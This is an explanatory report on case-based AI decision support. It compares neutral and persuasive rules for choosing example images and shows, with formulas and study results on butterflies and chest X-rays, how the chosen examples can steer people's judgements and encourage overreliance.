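# Persuasive and neutral AI decision support: how selected examples steer human judgement

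## What it means to support a decision with examples

Case-based decision support helps a person judge a new case by showing past cases with known answers beside it. Researchers have built such tools for pathologists, dermatologists and bank fraud analysts, usually with a machine-learning model to search the archive.

A person with no medical training has to say whether a chest X-ray (the test case) shows pneumonia. Next to it are two older X-rays, one labelled normal and one labelled pneumonia. These are the supporting examples. The person looks for the closer match and gives the answer that goes with it. If the normal example is replaced with another real, correctly labelled one that looks much less like the test case, the pneumonia example looks closer by comparison, and the person's answer may change even though the test case is the same. The choice of examples is therefore part of the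 advice, even without an explicit recommendation. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, gave crowdworkers a task of this kind, and the share of right answers ranged from 63.8 to 90.0 percent depending on the method used to pick the examples.

### Classes, representations and neighbours

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories, called classes. Here the classes are normal and pneumonia. The classifier learns from a training set, an archive of cases already labeled with the right answer. Liu and colleagues had 3,166 chest X-rays and put 60 percent, about 1,900 images, into the training set, which also supplied all the supporting examples. Given a test case, the classifier returns one class, the predicted label. An interface can show or hide this label. In these experiments, Liu and colleagues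 hid it and showed people only the images.

To find past cases that resemble a new one, a program needs a way to measure similarity. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because shifting an X-ray by a centimetre changes nearly every pixel. So a neural network first condenses each image into a list of numbers, called its representation (or, in many papers, its embedding). These numbers act as coordinates for a point in a space with a hundred or more dimensions, where images that the network encodes similarly lie close together. The nearest neighbour of a test case is the archived case whose point lies closest to it. A program can also search within one class, for example by finding the nearest neighbour among only the pneumonia cases.

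One way to find similar examples is to measure the distance between cases in the last hidden layer of a trained network, just before it produces an answer. In their survey of the field, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) credit this suggestion to Caruana and colleagues. Cases that are close together in this layer are ones the model processes similarly, so they carry some information about the model itself. But the person using the system sees only the images, not the layer. Poché and colleagues point out that someone shown two red, round objects may think the colour matters when the model responded to the shape.

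### From memory aid to image search

Supporting decisions with examples is an older idea than the neural networks that now find those examples. Case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, became a recognised AI method in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, a survey by Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025). In the full method, the computer retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises it to fit the new problem, and retains the result for next time.

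Kolodner (1991), in *Improving Human Decision Making through Case-Based Decision Aiding*, proposed a more modest role for the machine. Psychologists had observed that people are good at using a comparable past case but less good at remembering the right one. Since computers are good at retrieving cases, Kolodner proposed that the computer supply them and the person make the decision. Later tools largely keep to this attractive division of labour. But when a tool retrieves one case out of thousands, its selection already determines which past experience is treated as relevant, and the person can't easily see which cases were left out.

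Dermatology was an early field to try this with images. In *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, Baldi, Murace and colleagues (2009) collected 24,804 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions from 3,415 patients, all with known pathology, and built a search engine for them. *Automated Dermoscopy Image Analysis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* describes what a doctor sees in a search system called FIDE. The new lesion appears at the upper left, with thumbnails of the most similar past lesions below. Each thumbnail has its biopsy diagnosis and a dot, which is red for an unfavourable outcome and green for a normal one. Double-clicking a past image opens it for side-by-side comparison. The dots are convenient, and they also let a doctor count reds and greens before examining any image closely.

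Google researchers applied deep neural networks to the same job in pathology with SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), which Hegde, Hipp and colleagues (2019) describe in *Similar Image Search for Histopathology*. A digitised tissue slide can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, so the system cuts slides into small patches and turns each patch into 128 numbers. The network that does this was trained on about 500 million pictures of dogs, trees, manufactured objects and the like, but not on tissue. It saw the pictures in sets of three: a reference image, a second image of the same class, and a third of a different class. Training pushed the network to place the first two closer together than the first and third. This transferred fairly well to tissue. For patches of prostate tissue, at least one of the top five results showed the same tissue feature 63.9 percent of the time, against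 28.3 percent for random results. Hegde and colleagues note that "similar" has no single meaning here, since two patches can share an organ, a stain, a cancer or a cell structure, and the search has no information about which of these the doctor has in mind.

A companion paper, *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019), dealt with that problem by giving the doctor some control over which examples appear. SMILY shows about 15 nearest neighbours per page, along with their past diagnoses. The pathologist can crop the region that matters, pin a few results to get more like them, or move a slider to ask for more or fewer "fused glands", a feature that helps separate two grades of prostate cancer. The pathologist can also restrict the results to the diagnoses being compared. SMILY doesn't offer a diagnosis, so there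 is no predicted label for its examples to support.

In fraud detection, a model first flags a transaction, and an analyst then has to decide whether the flag is correct. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, designed a display that plots the flagged transaction among the past transactions most similar to it. Less similar transactions appear farther apart, and colour shows the true outcome. If many of the closest neighbours turned out to be false alarms, the analyst has grounds to doubt this alarm too. The designer chooses how similarity is measured, although the analyst sets how many neighbours appear. The measure can compare either the transactions themselves or how much each feature contributed to the model's score. These two methods can easily give different results. If a model first checks whether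 the amount exceeds $10,000, two transactions that differ only in amount may look nearly identical to the analyst but follow separate branches of the model.

It is less clear how far any of this has reached daily work. Weerts and colleagues tested their display on simulated users and then asked analysts at a large Dutch bank, who found it useful and easy to use. This does not show that the display improved fraud decisions. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, a reader study from the University Hospital Zurich, reported that the best retrieval methods had not entered routine consultation, partly because doctors could not see why the system had matched particular images. The 2025 survey by Pradeep and colleagues presents health care and fraud detection as fields where case-based explanation can help. Most of the evidence about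 examples and decisions therefore comes from prototypes and experiments.

### What the examples are for

An example can do several different jobs, and an example that suits one of them may be a poor choice for another.

One use of examples is to justify a prediction. The system shows only the nearest example with the predicted label, such as a similar pneumonia case when the model predicts pneumonia. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. They also warn against showing a similar case for which the model gives a different answer, because the example should reassure the user about the model's decision. However, every predicted label has a nearest neighbour in the archive, even when the label is wrong, so a matching case is weak evidence that the prediction is correct. The person could judge the prediction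 better if they knew how close the match is and whether the other class has a closer one.

Pathologists in the SMILY study wanted examples that would test their diagnosis rather than reassure them. To grade a prostate cancer, they start with a hypothesis, say grade 3, list the grades it could be confused with, and look for the most similar images across all of them. One pathologist described wanting "that safety net of...what else could this look like?" When examples are meant to help a person judge how uncertain an answer is, the most valuable image may be a close look-alike with a different diagnosis, which examples chosen to justify the answer would leave out.

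Examples can also be used for teaching. Hegde and colleagues imagine trainees using image search, instead of textbooks and atlases, to look up a lesion they do not recognise. Success then depends on how well the trainee handles later cases, perhaps without the tool. This requires examples that represent each class fairly, which the nearest neighbours of a single test case may not do. Liu and colleagues warn that their own methods could distort people's impression of the whole dataset by showing them only a small region around each test case.

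The selection rule is the procedure for choosing which supporting examples to show. The two most important rules in the rest of this report are neutral support, which shows the nearest example from every class, and persuasive support, which shows the nearest example with the predicted label and the furthest example from the other class.

Both names come from Liu and colleagues, who intended the neutral rule to lay out the evidence and leave the decision to the person. They used the persuasive rule to test their representations and do not recommend it in practice, even though it produced the higher scores in their experiments. Their reason is that human accuracy cannot be the only goal, since a designer could raise it by showing distant examples that nudge people towards a particular answer.

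### Following and rejecting the model

Whether a nudge does harm depends on whether the model is right, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the prediction | Person rejects the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Correct answer | Underreliance: the person loses a correct answer |
| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance: the person adopts the error | The person catches the error |

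Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. When there are only two classes, a person who rejects a wrong prediction must choose the correct one, but a doctor choosing among ten skin diseases can reject a wrong prediction and still choose the wrong disease.

When the model's prediction is hidden, "following" the model here means giving the answer it would have given. People cannot knowingly defer to a label they have not seen, but the supporting examples can still lead them to it. Some of this agreement would occur without the system. A radiologist who spots pneumonia unaided will agree with a correct model whatever examples appear, so only a comparison with unaided answers can show how much of the agreement the examples caused.

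Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. The basic classifier that Liu and colleagues trained was right on 97.3 percent of chest X-rays. A layperson who copied its every answer would have beaten every group in the experiment, but would have caught none of the classifier's mistakes, about 17 X-rays in a test set of about 630. If the person is there partly to catch those mistakes, a high score does not show that they are doing so. Expertise does not seem to be enough protection either. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts. A more recent review, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, adds that the benefit of good support varies with the clinician's experience and with how the system presents its advice.

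Ideally, a person's trust in a model is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how likely the model is to be right in each case. Someone who trusts a 97-percent-accurate model equally on every X-ray has the right level of trust on average but cannot tell which cases deserve a second look. More trust is also not always better. The twelve pathologists who compared SMILY with a conventional search screen rated SMILY's capability at 6 out of 7 and the conventional screen's at 4.7, yet Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy, though the study was too small to detect a subtle one. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the extra trust was deserved.

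Weerts and colleagues note that a model's raw confidence scores are often badly calibrated, so predictions made with 90 percent confidence may not be right nine times in ten. They discuss an alternative from Jiang and colleagues, a "trust score" that divides the distance from the test case to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. A high score means the case is much closer to the predicted class, and a score near one means it is about midway between the two. Neutral support uses pictures to show the person roughly these two distances. If the normal X-ray and the pneumonia X-ray both look very much like the new one, that is a warning that the prediction is uncertain, provided the person's judgement of similarity matches the model's measure. Persuasive support removes this warning because it always takes the second picture from the far end of the other class, so the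 gap looks wide whether the prediction is safe or close to a coin toss.

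## How a selection rule picks examples and pushes the decision

How far a display of examples moves someone's decision depends on which pictures the selection rule returns and how the person compares them with the test case. Formulas exist for both, and together they measure how strongly a set of real, correctly labelled examples can push the decision.

### The set-up and the rules

Liu and colleagues write f(x) for the true label of a case x and h(x) for its predicted label. A function g, usually the classifier without its final answering step, turns x into a representation, which is a list of 50 or 512 numbers in the versions they compared. The distance between two cases is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the corresponding numbers in their representations.

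Sorting the training set by label gives one group of past cases per class. The selection rule, which Liu and colleagues write as π, takes k labelled examples from these groups. The person sees the test case and the k examples and must choose one of the class labels.

For two classes, the rules work like this:

- Random: take one example from each pile by chance. The test case has no influence on the choice. (k = 2)
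- Justification: get the predicted label from the classifier. Measure the distance from the test case to every case in the pile with that label, and show the closest. (k = 1)
- Neutral: ignore the predicted label. Measure the distance to every case in every pile, and show the closest from each. (k = the number of classes)
- Persuasive: get the predicted label. Show the closest case from the pile with that label and the furthest case from the other pile. (k = 2)
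- Reverse of persuasive: get the predicted label. Show the furthest case from the pile with that label and the closest case from the other pile. (k = 2)

The single picture in a justification counts as a reason only if the search uses the classifier's own representation. Liu and colleagues warn that a second network, trained only to imitate human judgements of similarity, might find a better-looking match that has no connection with how the classifier reached its answer. They call that persuasion too, but it works differently from the persuasive rule, which can keep the classifier's own representation and still steer the decision by changing which pictures appear.

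The reverse rule pushes the person away from the prediction. With two classes, it produces exactly the display that the persuasive rule would produce if the classifier had predicted the other label. Poché and colleagues describe almost the same pair of pictures as a counterfactual, the nearest past case that the model classifies differently, and a semi-factual, the furthest past case that it classifies the same way. They consider the two complementary because together they show roughly where the model's boundary lies. A person could use the pair this way if they knew the prediction and what each picture stood for, but anyone who just looks for the closer match will choose the counterfactual's label, against the model.

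With two hundred classes, the neutral rule would need two hundred pictures. *PCNN* (2023) tried a shorter version on a dataset of bird species. One group of people saw one picture from each of the model's five highest-ranked classes, and another saw five pictures from the top class alone. Both groups then accepted or rejected the model's first choice. The mixed display is closer to neutral support, but the model's ranking still determines which rival classes appear, and the true class is left out if it ranks below fifth.

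### How the reader turns pictures into an answer

Liu and colleagues assume that people follow a "natural strategy" of finding the example that looks most like the test case and answering with its label. Under this assumption, if the pneumonia picture is even slightly more similar to the test case than the other examples are, the person answers pneumonia every time.

Real people are less consistent when two pictures are almost equally close, and psychologists have a graded version of the same idea. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that the chance of carrying a response over from one item to another falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, outline where the curve comes from. Suppose someone eats a bitter berry.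 They assume it belongs to some region of bitter things, but don't know the region's location, size or shape. Most of the regions that could contain this berry also contain very similar berries, but few contain very different ones. Averaging over the possible regions gives a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens out.

The curve fits photographs as well as laboratory shapes. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) reports that an exponential curve accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in people's similarity judgements for animals, fruits and vegetables. The judgements were averaged over many trials, sorted into 100 bins, so one person's judgements of one display will be much less regular.

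To get from similarity to a choice of label, exemplar theories assume that people classify a new thing by comparing it with individual examples they have stored, as *The generalized context model* (2012) explains in plain terms. Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, gives the calculation. Add up the similarity of the new item to every stored example of a class, multiply by any bias the person has towards that class, and divide by the same total for all classes together. When each class has just one example, there is nothing to add up, and the formula reduces to an older one, the similarity-choice model. A display with one picture per class is such a case, if the person relies on the pictures alone. With no bias, the probability of answering A is

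P(A) = exp(−c·dA) / (exp(−c·dA) + exp(−c·dB))

where dA and dB are the distances from the test case to the A example and the B example, and c is the reader's sensitivity to distance. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(−c·dA) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c·(dB − dA)))

so only the gap between the two distances matters. If c is zero, the reader tosses a coin. As c grows, the reader approaches the all-or-nothing one that Liu and colleagues assume.

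The selection rule has to use distances as the reader perceives them. A classifier's distances match those only if its representation fits human judgement, which ordinary training does not ensure. Attention also changes the distances a reader perceives. In Nosofsky's model, attending to one feature makes differences in that feature count more and differences in other features count less, so two people who attend to different features may find different matches in the same display.

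Nosofsky tested how well the formula describes people. He had students name 16 semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line, and used their mistakes to work out how similar the shapes looked. These similarities predicted how other students sorted the shapes into two groups in four tasks. However, he analysed only students who reached a set level of performance, which left 41 of 83 in one task. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) uses a current form of the model for 120 rock images in ten categories. This form includes a lapse rate, for the times when people answer at random, and an exponent that makes choices more or less decisive. With one example per class, this exponent multiplies c.

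Neither experiment resembles a doctor with three X-rays on a screen. A radiologist also remembers hundreds of other X-rays, and in an exemplar model those count too. *How do we generalize?* (2021) points out that outside the laboratory it isn't clear whether one stored example is the neighbour's dog or each sighting of it. The two-picture formula therefore predicts the judgement of a novice, who has few other examples to remember, better than that of an expert. It is good enough to compare selection rules, but not to forecast the percentage of people who will be misled.

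### One test case on a line

Suppose that a single number between 0 and 1 represents each chest X-ray, and that the reader and the classifier measure distance the same way. The archive holds three cases of class A (normal), at 0.48, 0.30 and 0.10, and three of class B (pneumonia), at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. The test case is at 0.52 and is pneumonia. The classifier labels everything below 0.53 normal. This cut-off sorts all six archived cases correctly but gets the test case wrong. The reader's sensitivity, c, is 10.

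Under neutral support, the reader sees the normal case at 0.48 and the pneumonia case at 0.55. The distances are 0.04 and 0.03, so the similarities are exp(−0.4) = 0.670 and exp(−0.3) = 0.741. The chance that the reader answers "pneumonia" is 0.741 / (0.741 + 0.670), or about 52 percent. The reader is close to guessing, which seems right for a case almost midway between the two.

Persuasive support keeps the normal example at 0.48 and replaces the pneumonia example with the one at 0.95. That example is 0.43 away from the case being judged, so its similarity is exp(−4.3) = 0.014. The chance of "normal" rises to 0.670 / (0.670 + 0.014), or about 98 percent. The reverse rule shows the normal example at 0.10 and the pneumonia example at 0.55, and the chance of "pneumonia" becomes 98 percent.

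| Rule (prediction: normal) | Normal example | Pneumonia example | Chance of "normal" | Chance of "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.48 | 0.55 | 48% | 52% |
| Persuasive | 0.48 | 0.95 | 98% | 2% |
| Reverse of persuasive | 0.10 | 0.55 | 2% | 98% |
| Random, average of all nine pairs | any | any | 48% | 52% |

Every picture in these displays is real and has its correct label. The test case is the same throughout, and so is the reader.

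The random rule gives the same average chance of "pneumonia" as the neutral rule here, but the chance ranges from 2 to 98 percent across its nine possible pairs. The persuasive pair and its reverse produce the two extremes, as they would in any archive. The chance of a label rises when its own example is closer and when the other class's example is further away. So when a display shows one picture per class, the nearest example of one class paired with the furthest of the other always pushes the decision most strongly.

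A reader's prior opinion can only partly offset the persuasive display, which multiplies the odds of answering "normal" by about 49. Someone who leans towards pneumonia at four to one before looking at the examples would still answer "normal" about 93 percent of the time. The effect depends on c. A reader with no prior opinion would answer "normal" 88 percent of the time with c = 5, instead of 98 percent, and only 60 percent of the time with c = 1.

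### The push when the model is wrong

The persuasive rule selects the examples that best support the classifier's prediction, without using the true label. If the classifier's cut-off were 0.51 instead of 0.53, it would still sort the six archived cases correctly, and it would now get the test case right. The persuasive display would then give "pneumonia" 98 percent. So an almost arbitrary choice of cut-off, which the training data cannot settle, moves the reader from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other. The neutral display is the same with either cut-off.

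The line also shows how much warning persuasive support removes. For an easy test case at 0.90, which the classifier correctly calls pneumonia, neutral support shows pictures at 0.48 and 0.95, and the chance of a "pneumonia" answer is 98 percent. For the borderline case, it is 52 percent. Persuasive support raises the chance to 99.9 percent for the easy case and to 98 percent for the borderline case, where the answer is wrong.

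In their ethics statement, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when the prediction is wrong, the rule pairs the furthest example of the true class with the nearest example of the wrong class, the opposite of what they designed it to do. They add that this may lead to overreliance or even "adversarial supports".

Hiding the predicted label, as was done in the experiments, conceals less than it seems to. Under the persuasive rule, the picture that looks closer carries the predicted label, except in the rare case that every example in the other class is closer still. In one simulation, the test cases were drawings of two fictional insects, and the simulated reader judged similarity only by tail length and texture, which have nothing to do with the species. On its own, this reader would be right half the time. With persuasive support from a representation trained to match its sense of similarity,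 it named the right species every time. The classifier was almost perfectly accurate on this task, and the choice of pictures conveyed its predictions to the reader.

People can treat a visible label as advice, and perhaps distrust it. They can't do the same with the selected examples if they don't know the selection rule, because the advice seems like their own observation that one picture is a better match.

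### What the far picture adds

One argument for the persuasive rule, suggested by Liu and colleagues, is that a large visual difference between the two examples makes the comparison easier and helps people form a boundary between the classes with as wide a margin as possible. A novice who can't tell two similar X-rays apart may well be able to distinguish two very different ones.

But the boundary may be in the wrong place. A reader who sets it halfway between the two persuasive pictures (0.48 and 0.95) would set it at 0.715 and classify two of the three archived pneumonia cases as normal. The midpoint between the neutral pictures is 0.515, which sorts all six cases correctly.

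The least similar example in a class could also be an outlier and give people a false idea of the class, as Liu and colleagues note. A search for the furthest case tends to pick oddities, such as a badly exposed image, a patient with unusual anatomy or a labelling mistake. It also tends to return the same ones. On the line, the pneumonia case at 0.95 is the furthest pneumonia case for every test case below 0.75. A reader working through a series of X-rays that the classifier calls normal would see it repeatedly and might come to think that pneumonia usually looks like that.

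The far picture provides almost no evidence about the test case. Its similarity is only 0.014, so the display works much like a justification. But it looks like a fair comparison because it shows one picture from each class. A person who would ask "compared with what?" about a single matching X-ray may not think to ask it about two.

### Is neutral support neutral?

The neutral rule does not use the predicted label, so it cannot favour that label directly. The examples it picks can still favour the wrong answer, though only slightly in a borderline case. If the pneumonia case were at 0.50 instead of 0.52, the normal example would be slightly closer, and the reader would answer "normal" 57 percent of the time.

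The rule does, however, depend on the classifier's representation, and training a classifier consists largely of separating the classes in that representation. In the insect simulation, the reader whose sense of similarity had no bearing on the species scored about 76 percent with neutral support, compared with 50 percent alone. The extra accuracy came from the way the representation picked the neighbours. This helped because the classifier was nearly always right. With a worse classifier, the neighbours picked this way would also lead the reader into mistakes.

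Neutral support also doesn't show how common each class is. If four more pneumonia cases were added to the archive, at 0.57, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.61, the neutral display for the test case at 0.52 wouldn't change, because the nearest pneumonia case would still be the one at 0.55. The reader's figure for pneumonia would stay at 52 percent. For a reader who could see the whole archive and added up the similarities as in Nosofsky's model, it would rise from 54 to 79 percent. Four of the five nearest cases would now be pneumonia, but the display would still show one of each class. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023) describes a related problem for classifiers that take a vote among the nearest neighbours. If the screen shows only some of the neighbours used in the vote, the majority shown can differ from the majority that decided the prediction.

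Leaving out the class frequencies could do little harm in the chest X-ray experiment, since Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of normal and pneumonia images, 1,583 of each. But in a clinic where one X-ray in twenty shows pneumonia, two equally good matches should leave a doctor thinking that pneumonia is unlikely, and the display doesn't show this. Frequency can also affect how well the examples match, because the more cases a class has in the archive, the closer its nearest one is likely to be to the new X-ray. This applies whether or not the archive has the same proportions as the clinic.

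Liu and colleagues chose to show only a small region so that people could "zoom in" on confusing cases, though they admit that this can distort people's impression of the dataset. But the nearest examples are often not typical of their class. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours picked to represent the predicted class. The ordinary neighbours were further from the class's central example, at a distance of 5.55, compared with 4.14 for the representative ones. On the line, the most typical cases are those in the middle of each class, at 0.30 and 0.70. Neither appears in the neutral, persuasive or reverse display for the test case at 0.52.

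Poché and colleagues point out that where the archive is sparse, even the nearest example may be far from the test case. The choice formula depends only on the gap between the distances, so its result does not reflect how far away both examples are. A test case at 1.50, well outside anything in the archive, would get a neutral display with pictures at 0.48 and 0.95. The reader would answer "pneumonia" 99 percent of the time, though neither picture looks much like the test case. A person can see that both matches are bad but cannot record that on a form that accepts only two answers.

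Liu and colleagues admit that close to the boundary, by contrast, all three pictures may look so alike that people cannot tell them apart. The exponential curve may understate this difficulty. For items that are very easy to confuse, Nosofsky found that similarity follows a bell-shaped curve, which is flat at very small distances. In his naming task, the best bell-shaped version accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the mistakes, and the best exponential version for 91 percent. With a bell-shaped curve, scaled so that the persuasive display still gives "normal" 98 percent, neutral support gives "pneumonia" only 50.4 percent. A near-tie is useful if the person can order another test or ask a colleague, but it leaves them guessing if they must pick one of two labels.

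Liu and colleagues suggest that such cases may need examples from further away, whose differences are easier to spot. On the line, showing the middle case of each class would raise the reader's chance of answering correctly from 52 to 60 percent. But someone has to choose the distance and move both examples outward together. If only the normal example moves, to 0.30, and the pneumonia example stays at 0.55, the reader answers "pneumonia" 87 percent of the time. If only the pneumonia example moves, to 0.70, and the normal one stays at 0.48, the reader answers "normal" 80 percent of the time.

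## Whose similarity counts, and what the 2023 experiments found

The reader and the classifier measured distance in the same way on the number line, but they usually don't with real images. The nearest example by the classifier's measure can therefore look like a poor match to a person.

A classifier can place images close together that people would not consider similar, because its training only rewards predicting the right label. Liu and colleagues used photographs of two species of butterfly and two of moth. The butterflies were ringlets, which are brown, and peacocks, which are red with large eye-spots. Training a network only to tell butterflies from moths does not reward it for separating ringlets from peacocks, so a ringlet's nearest neighbour may well be a peacock. The network can also rely on features that people would not think to use. If most of the moths in an archive sat on bark,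 the network could use the bark to predict the label, and it could place two moths on similar bark close together even if their wings looked very different. Liu and colleagues add that classifiers almost always pick up some patterns that people find counterintuitive or cannot see at all.

Researchers can measure the mismatch by showing people a reference image and two others, asking which of the two looks more like the reference, and checking whether the classifier's distances give the same answer. Chance agreement is 50 percent. The ordinary classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained named the right class about 97 percent of the time, but they agreed with people on 61 to 63 percent of the butterfly and moth comparisons and 57 to 59 percent of the chest X-ray comparisons. A ready-made measure of visual similarity agreed with people on about 55 percent of the butterfly and moth comparisons.

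### Training on human comparisons

Liu and colleagues used the same kind of question to train the network. Crowdworkers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, saw a reference image with two candidates below it and chose the one that looked more similar. Each answer forms a triplet of the reference, the chosen candidate and the rejected one. For butterflies and moths, 80 people answered 50 questions each, which gave 4,000 triplets. Chest X-rays were harder to compare, so 100 people answered 20 questions each, which gave 2,000.

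The network then trained on two goals at once, with a number λ between 0 and 1 setting the balance between them:

total loss = λ × (classification loss) + (1 − λ) × (triplet loss)

A loss is a penalty that training tries to make small. The classification loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, added up over the labelled images. It is close to zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The triplet loss adds up the following penalty over all the triplets:

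max(d⁺ − d⁻ + 1, 0)

Here d⁺ is the distance from the reference to the candidate the person chose, and d⁻ is the distance to the other one. The penalty is zero if the rejected candidate is at least 1 further away than the chosen one. Suppose d⁺ is 2.0 and d⁻ is 2.4. The network has the candidates in the right order, but the gap is only 0.4, so the penalty is 0.6. If the distances were swapped, the penalty would be 1.4. SMILY's training worked in much the same way, except that class labels rather than people's choices determined which image should be closer.

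With λ = 1, the triplets have no influence and the result is an ordinary classifier. Here, "ordinary representation" means the one this classifier produces. With λ = 0, the network learns only what looks alike and cannot classify. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and call the result a human-compatible representation. In their simulations, the balance between the two goals made little difference. Adding the second goal also reduced accuracy only slightly. On chest X-rays, the different versions of the human-compatible classifier were right 95.4 to 97.1 percent of the time, against 97.3 percent for the ordinary one.

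People's similarity judgements sometimes contradict the labels. For example, a crowdworker may decide that a moth looks more like the reference butterfly than another butterfly does. Such conflicts occurred in about 16 percent of the butterfly and moth triplets and 21 percent of the X-ray triplets. Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the network without these triplets and used one in the butterfly study with people, so that version learned from human judgements only where they did not conflict with the labels.

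Liu and colleagues collected their triplets from Prolific workers living in the United States, who they acknowledge may judge similarity by superficial or eye-catching features. They also warn that similarity judgements based on X-rays from one gender or racial group may not apply to other patients.

An earlier paper, *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (2021), optimised representations directly for human performance. By that measure, a display that nudges people to the right answer scores as well as one that informs them.

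### Why a second model would not do

It would be easier to leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, on triplets only, to find examples that look good. This approach could deceive someone, and Liu and colleagues reject it as persuasion rather than justification.

Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray as pneumonia because of a mark that one hospital's machine leaves in the corner of the film. A second network, which compares images only by how alike they look to people, retrieves an old pneumonia case with a similar shadow on the left lung. The doctor sees both shadows and concludes that the classifier based its prediction on the shadow. The shadows are similar and the old case was pneumonia, but the shadow had nothing to do with the prediction. A doctor who saw the classifier's own nearest neighbour, an X-ray with the same mark but quite different lungs, would at least have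 reason to be suspicious.

Liu and colleagues want examples that are both "interpretable" (they look similar to a person) and "faithful" (they are close in the classifier's representation). Their single representation is meant to provide both, because the classifier computes its answer from the same numbers the search uses to measure distance.

I think this argument only partly succeeds. Half of the training now arranges images by whatever people notice, some of which may have no bearing on the label. Two X-rays could be neighbours because both patients have broad shoulders, even though the classifier's final step ignores shoulders. Sharing a representation rules out the crudest kind of false reason, but it doesn't guarantee that the visible resemblance produced the prediction. The experiments measured how similar the examples looked and what people answered, but did not test this link.

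### The simulated insects

Before testing the method on people, Liu and colleagues tested it on 2,000 drawings of the two fictional insects, whose species depends only on the size of the head and body. They simulated a reader who judged similarity by a weighted mix of these features and the two irrelevant ones, and generated 40,000 triplets from those judgements. By changing the weights, they could vary how well the reader's similarity judgements predicted the species.

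A reader who matched each insect to the most similar known one would be right 92 percent of the time. With neutral support, the same reader's accuracy was 94.9 percent using the human-compatible representation and 89.7 percent using the ordinary one. A network trained only on similarity did worst, at 86.8 percent. Persuasive support using the human-compatible representation gave 100 percent accuracy.

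These figures depend heavily on discarding the triplets that contradict the labels. When Liu and colleagues kept them, neutral accuracy for the same reader fell to 88.0 percent, slightly below its level with the ordinary representation. With all the triplets included, the human-compatible representation did worse than the ordinary one for five of the six simulated readers. It did better only for the reader whose sense of similarity fitted the species perfectly. Persuasive accuracy stayed above 99 percent throughout.

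The filter may simply have been feeding the network the labels a second time. Liu and colleagues tested this by making up triplets from the labels alone, always treating the insect of the same species as the more similar one. Neutral accuracy dropped to 72.3 percent. They then used only triplets in which both candidates belonged to the same species, so that the choice between them could reveal nothing about the label, and accuracy was 96.0 percent. The useful information was about which insects look alike within a species. Judgements across species were harmful when what looked similar to the reader conflicted with the label, which is when a person most needs help.

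Liu and colleagues also reduced the number of triplets. Neutral support then lost its advantage and drifted towards the level of the ordinary representation. Persuasive support stayed at 100 percent for the insects, and remained strong with very few triplets in similar simulations for the butterflies and the X-rays. This is probably because the two pictures differ more in their similarity to the test case under persuasive support. In neutral support both pictures are close to the test case, so a small error in the network's measure of similarity can reverse their order. In persuasive support one is close and the other distant, so a rough measure of what people find similar is enough. If this holds for real people, steering them requires much less knowledge of how they judge similarity than informing them does.

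### The studies with people

For the butterfly study, Liu and colleagues took 200 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and kept 40 as test cases. They recruited 161 Prolific workers in April and May 2022, excluded three who failed attention checks, and used the first 30 responses in each of five groups. Everyone saw the test images in random order, each beside one butterfly and one moth chosen by a rule that differed between groups. Nobody saw the classifier's prediction. The median participant finished in just under four minutes, or less than six seconds per image.

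The X-ray study, run in September 2022, followed the same plan but gave participants more preparation. They had no medical training, so they first saw basic instructions showing where the lungs and heart are, then answered a question about what to examine. Of the 296 people recruited, 34 failed that question and 10 failed later attention checks, leaving 252, or about 50 per group. The pneumonia cases were either bacterial or viral, and participants did not have to tell the two apart.

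The ordinary classifier was right on 97.5 percent of the butterfly and moth test images, about the same as on the X-rays. People's accuracy was as follows:

| Selection rule | Representation | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral | ordinary | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Neutral | human-compatible | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive | ordinary | 79.5% | 77.0% |
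| Persuasive | human-compatible | 97.8% | 90.0% |

The ordinary representation was a poor source of neutral examples. A classifier can be right 39 times out of 40 and still choose examples that confuse the people using it. On X-rays, the representation's nearest neighbours were no more useful than random examples, since the two-point difference is well within chance. On butterflies and moths, they were clearly worse than random ones, by 17 points.

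With the human-compatible representation, accuracy with neutral decision support rose by almost 35 percentage points on butterflies and moths and by 15 on X-rays. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance. The X-ray participants had only just learned where the lungs are, so 79 percent accuracy on the pneumonia task is a good result, and they reached it without a display designed to persuade them.

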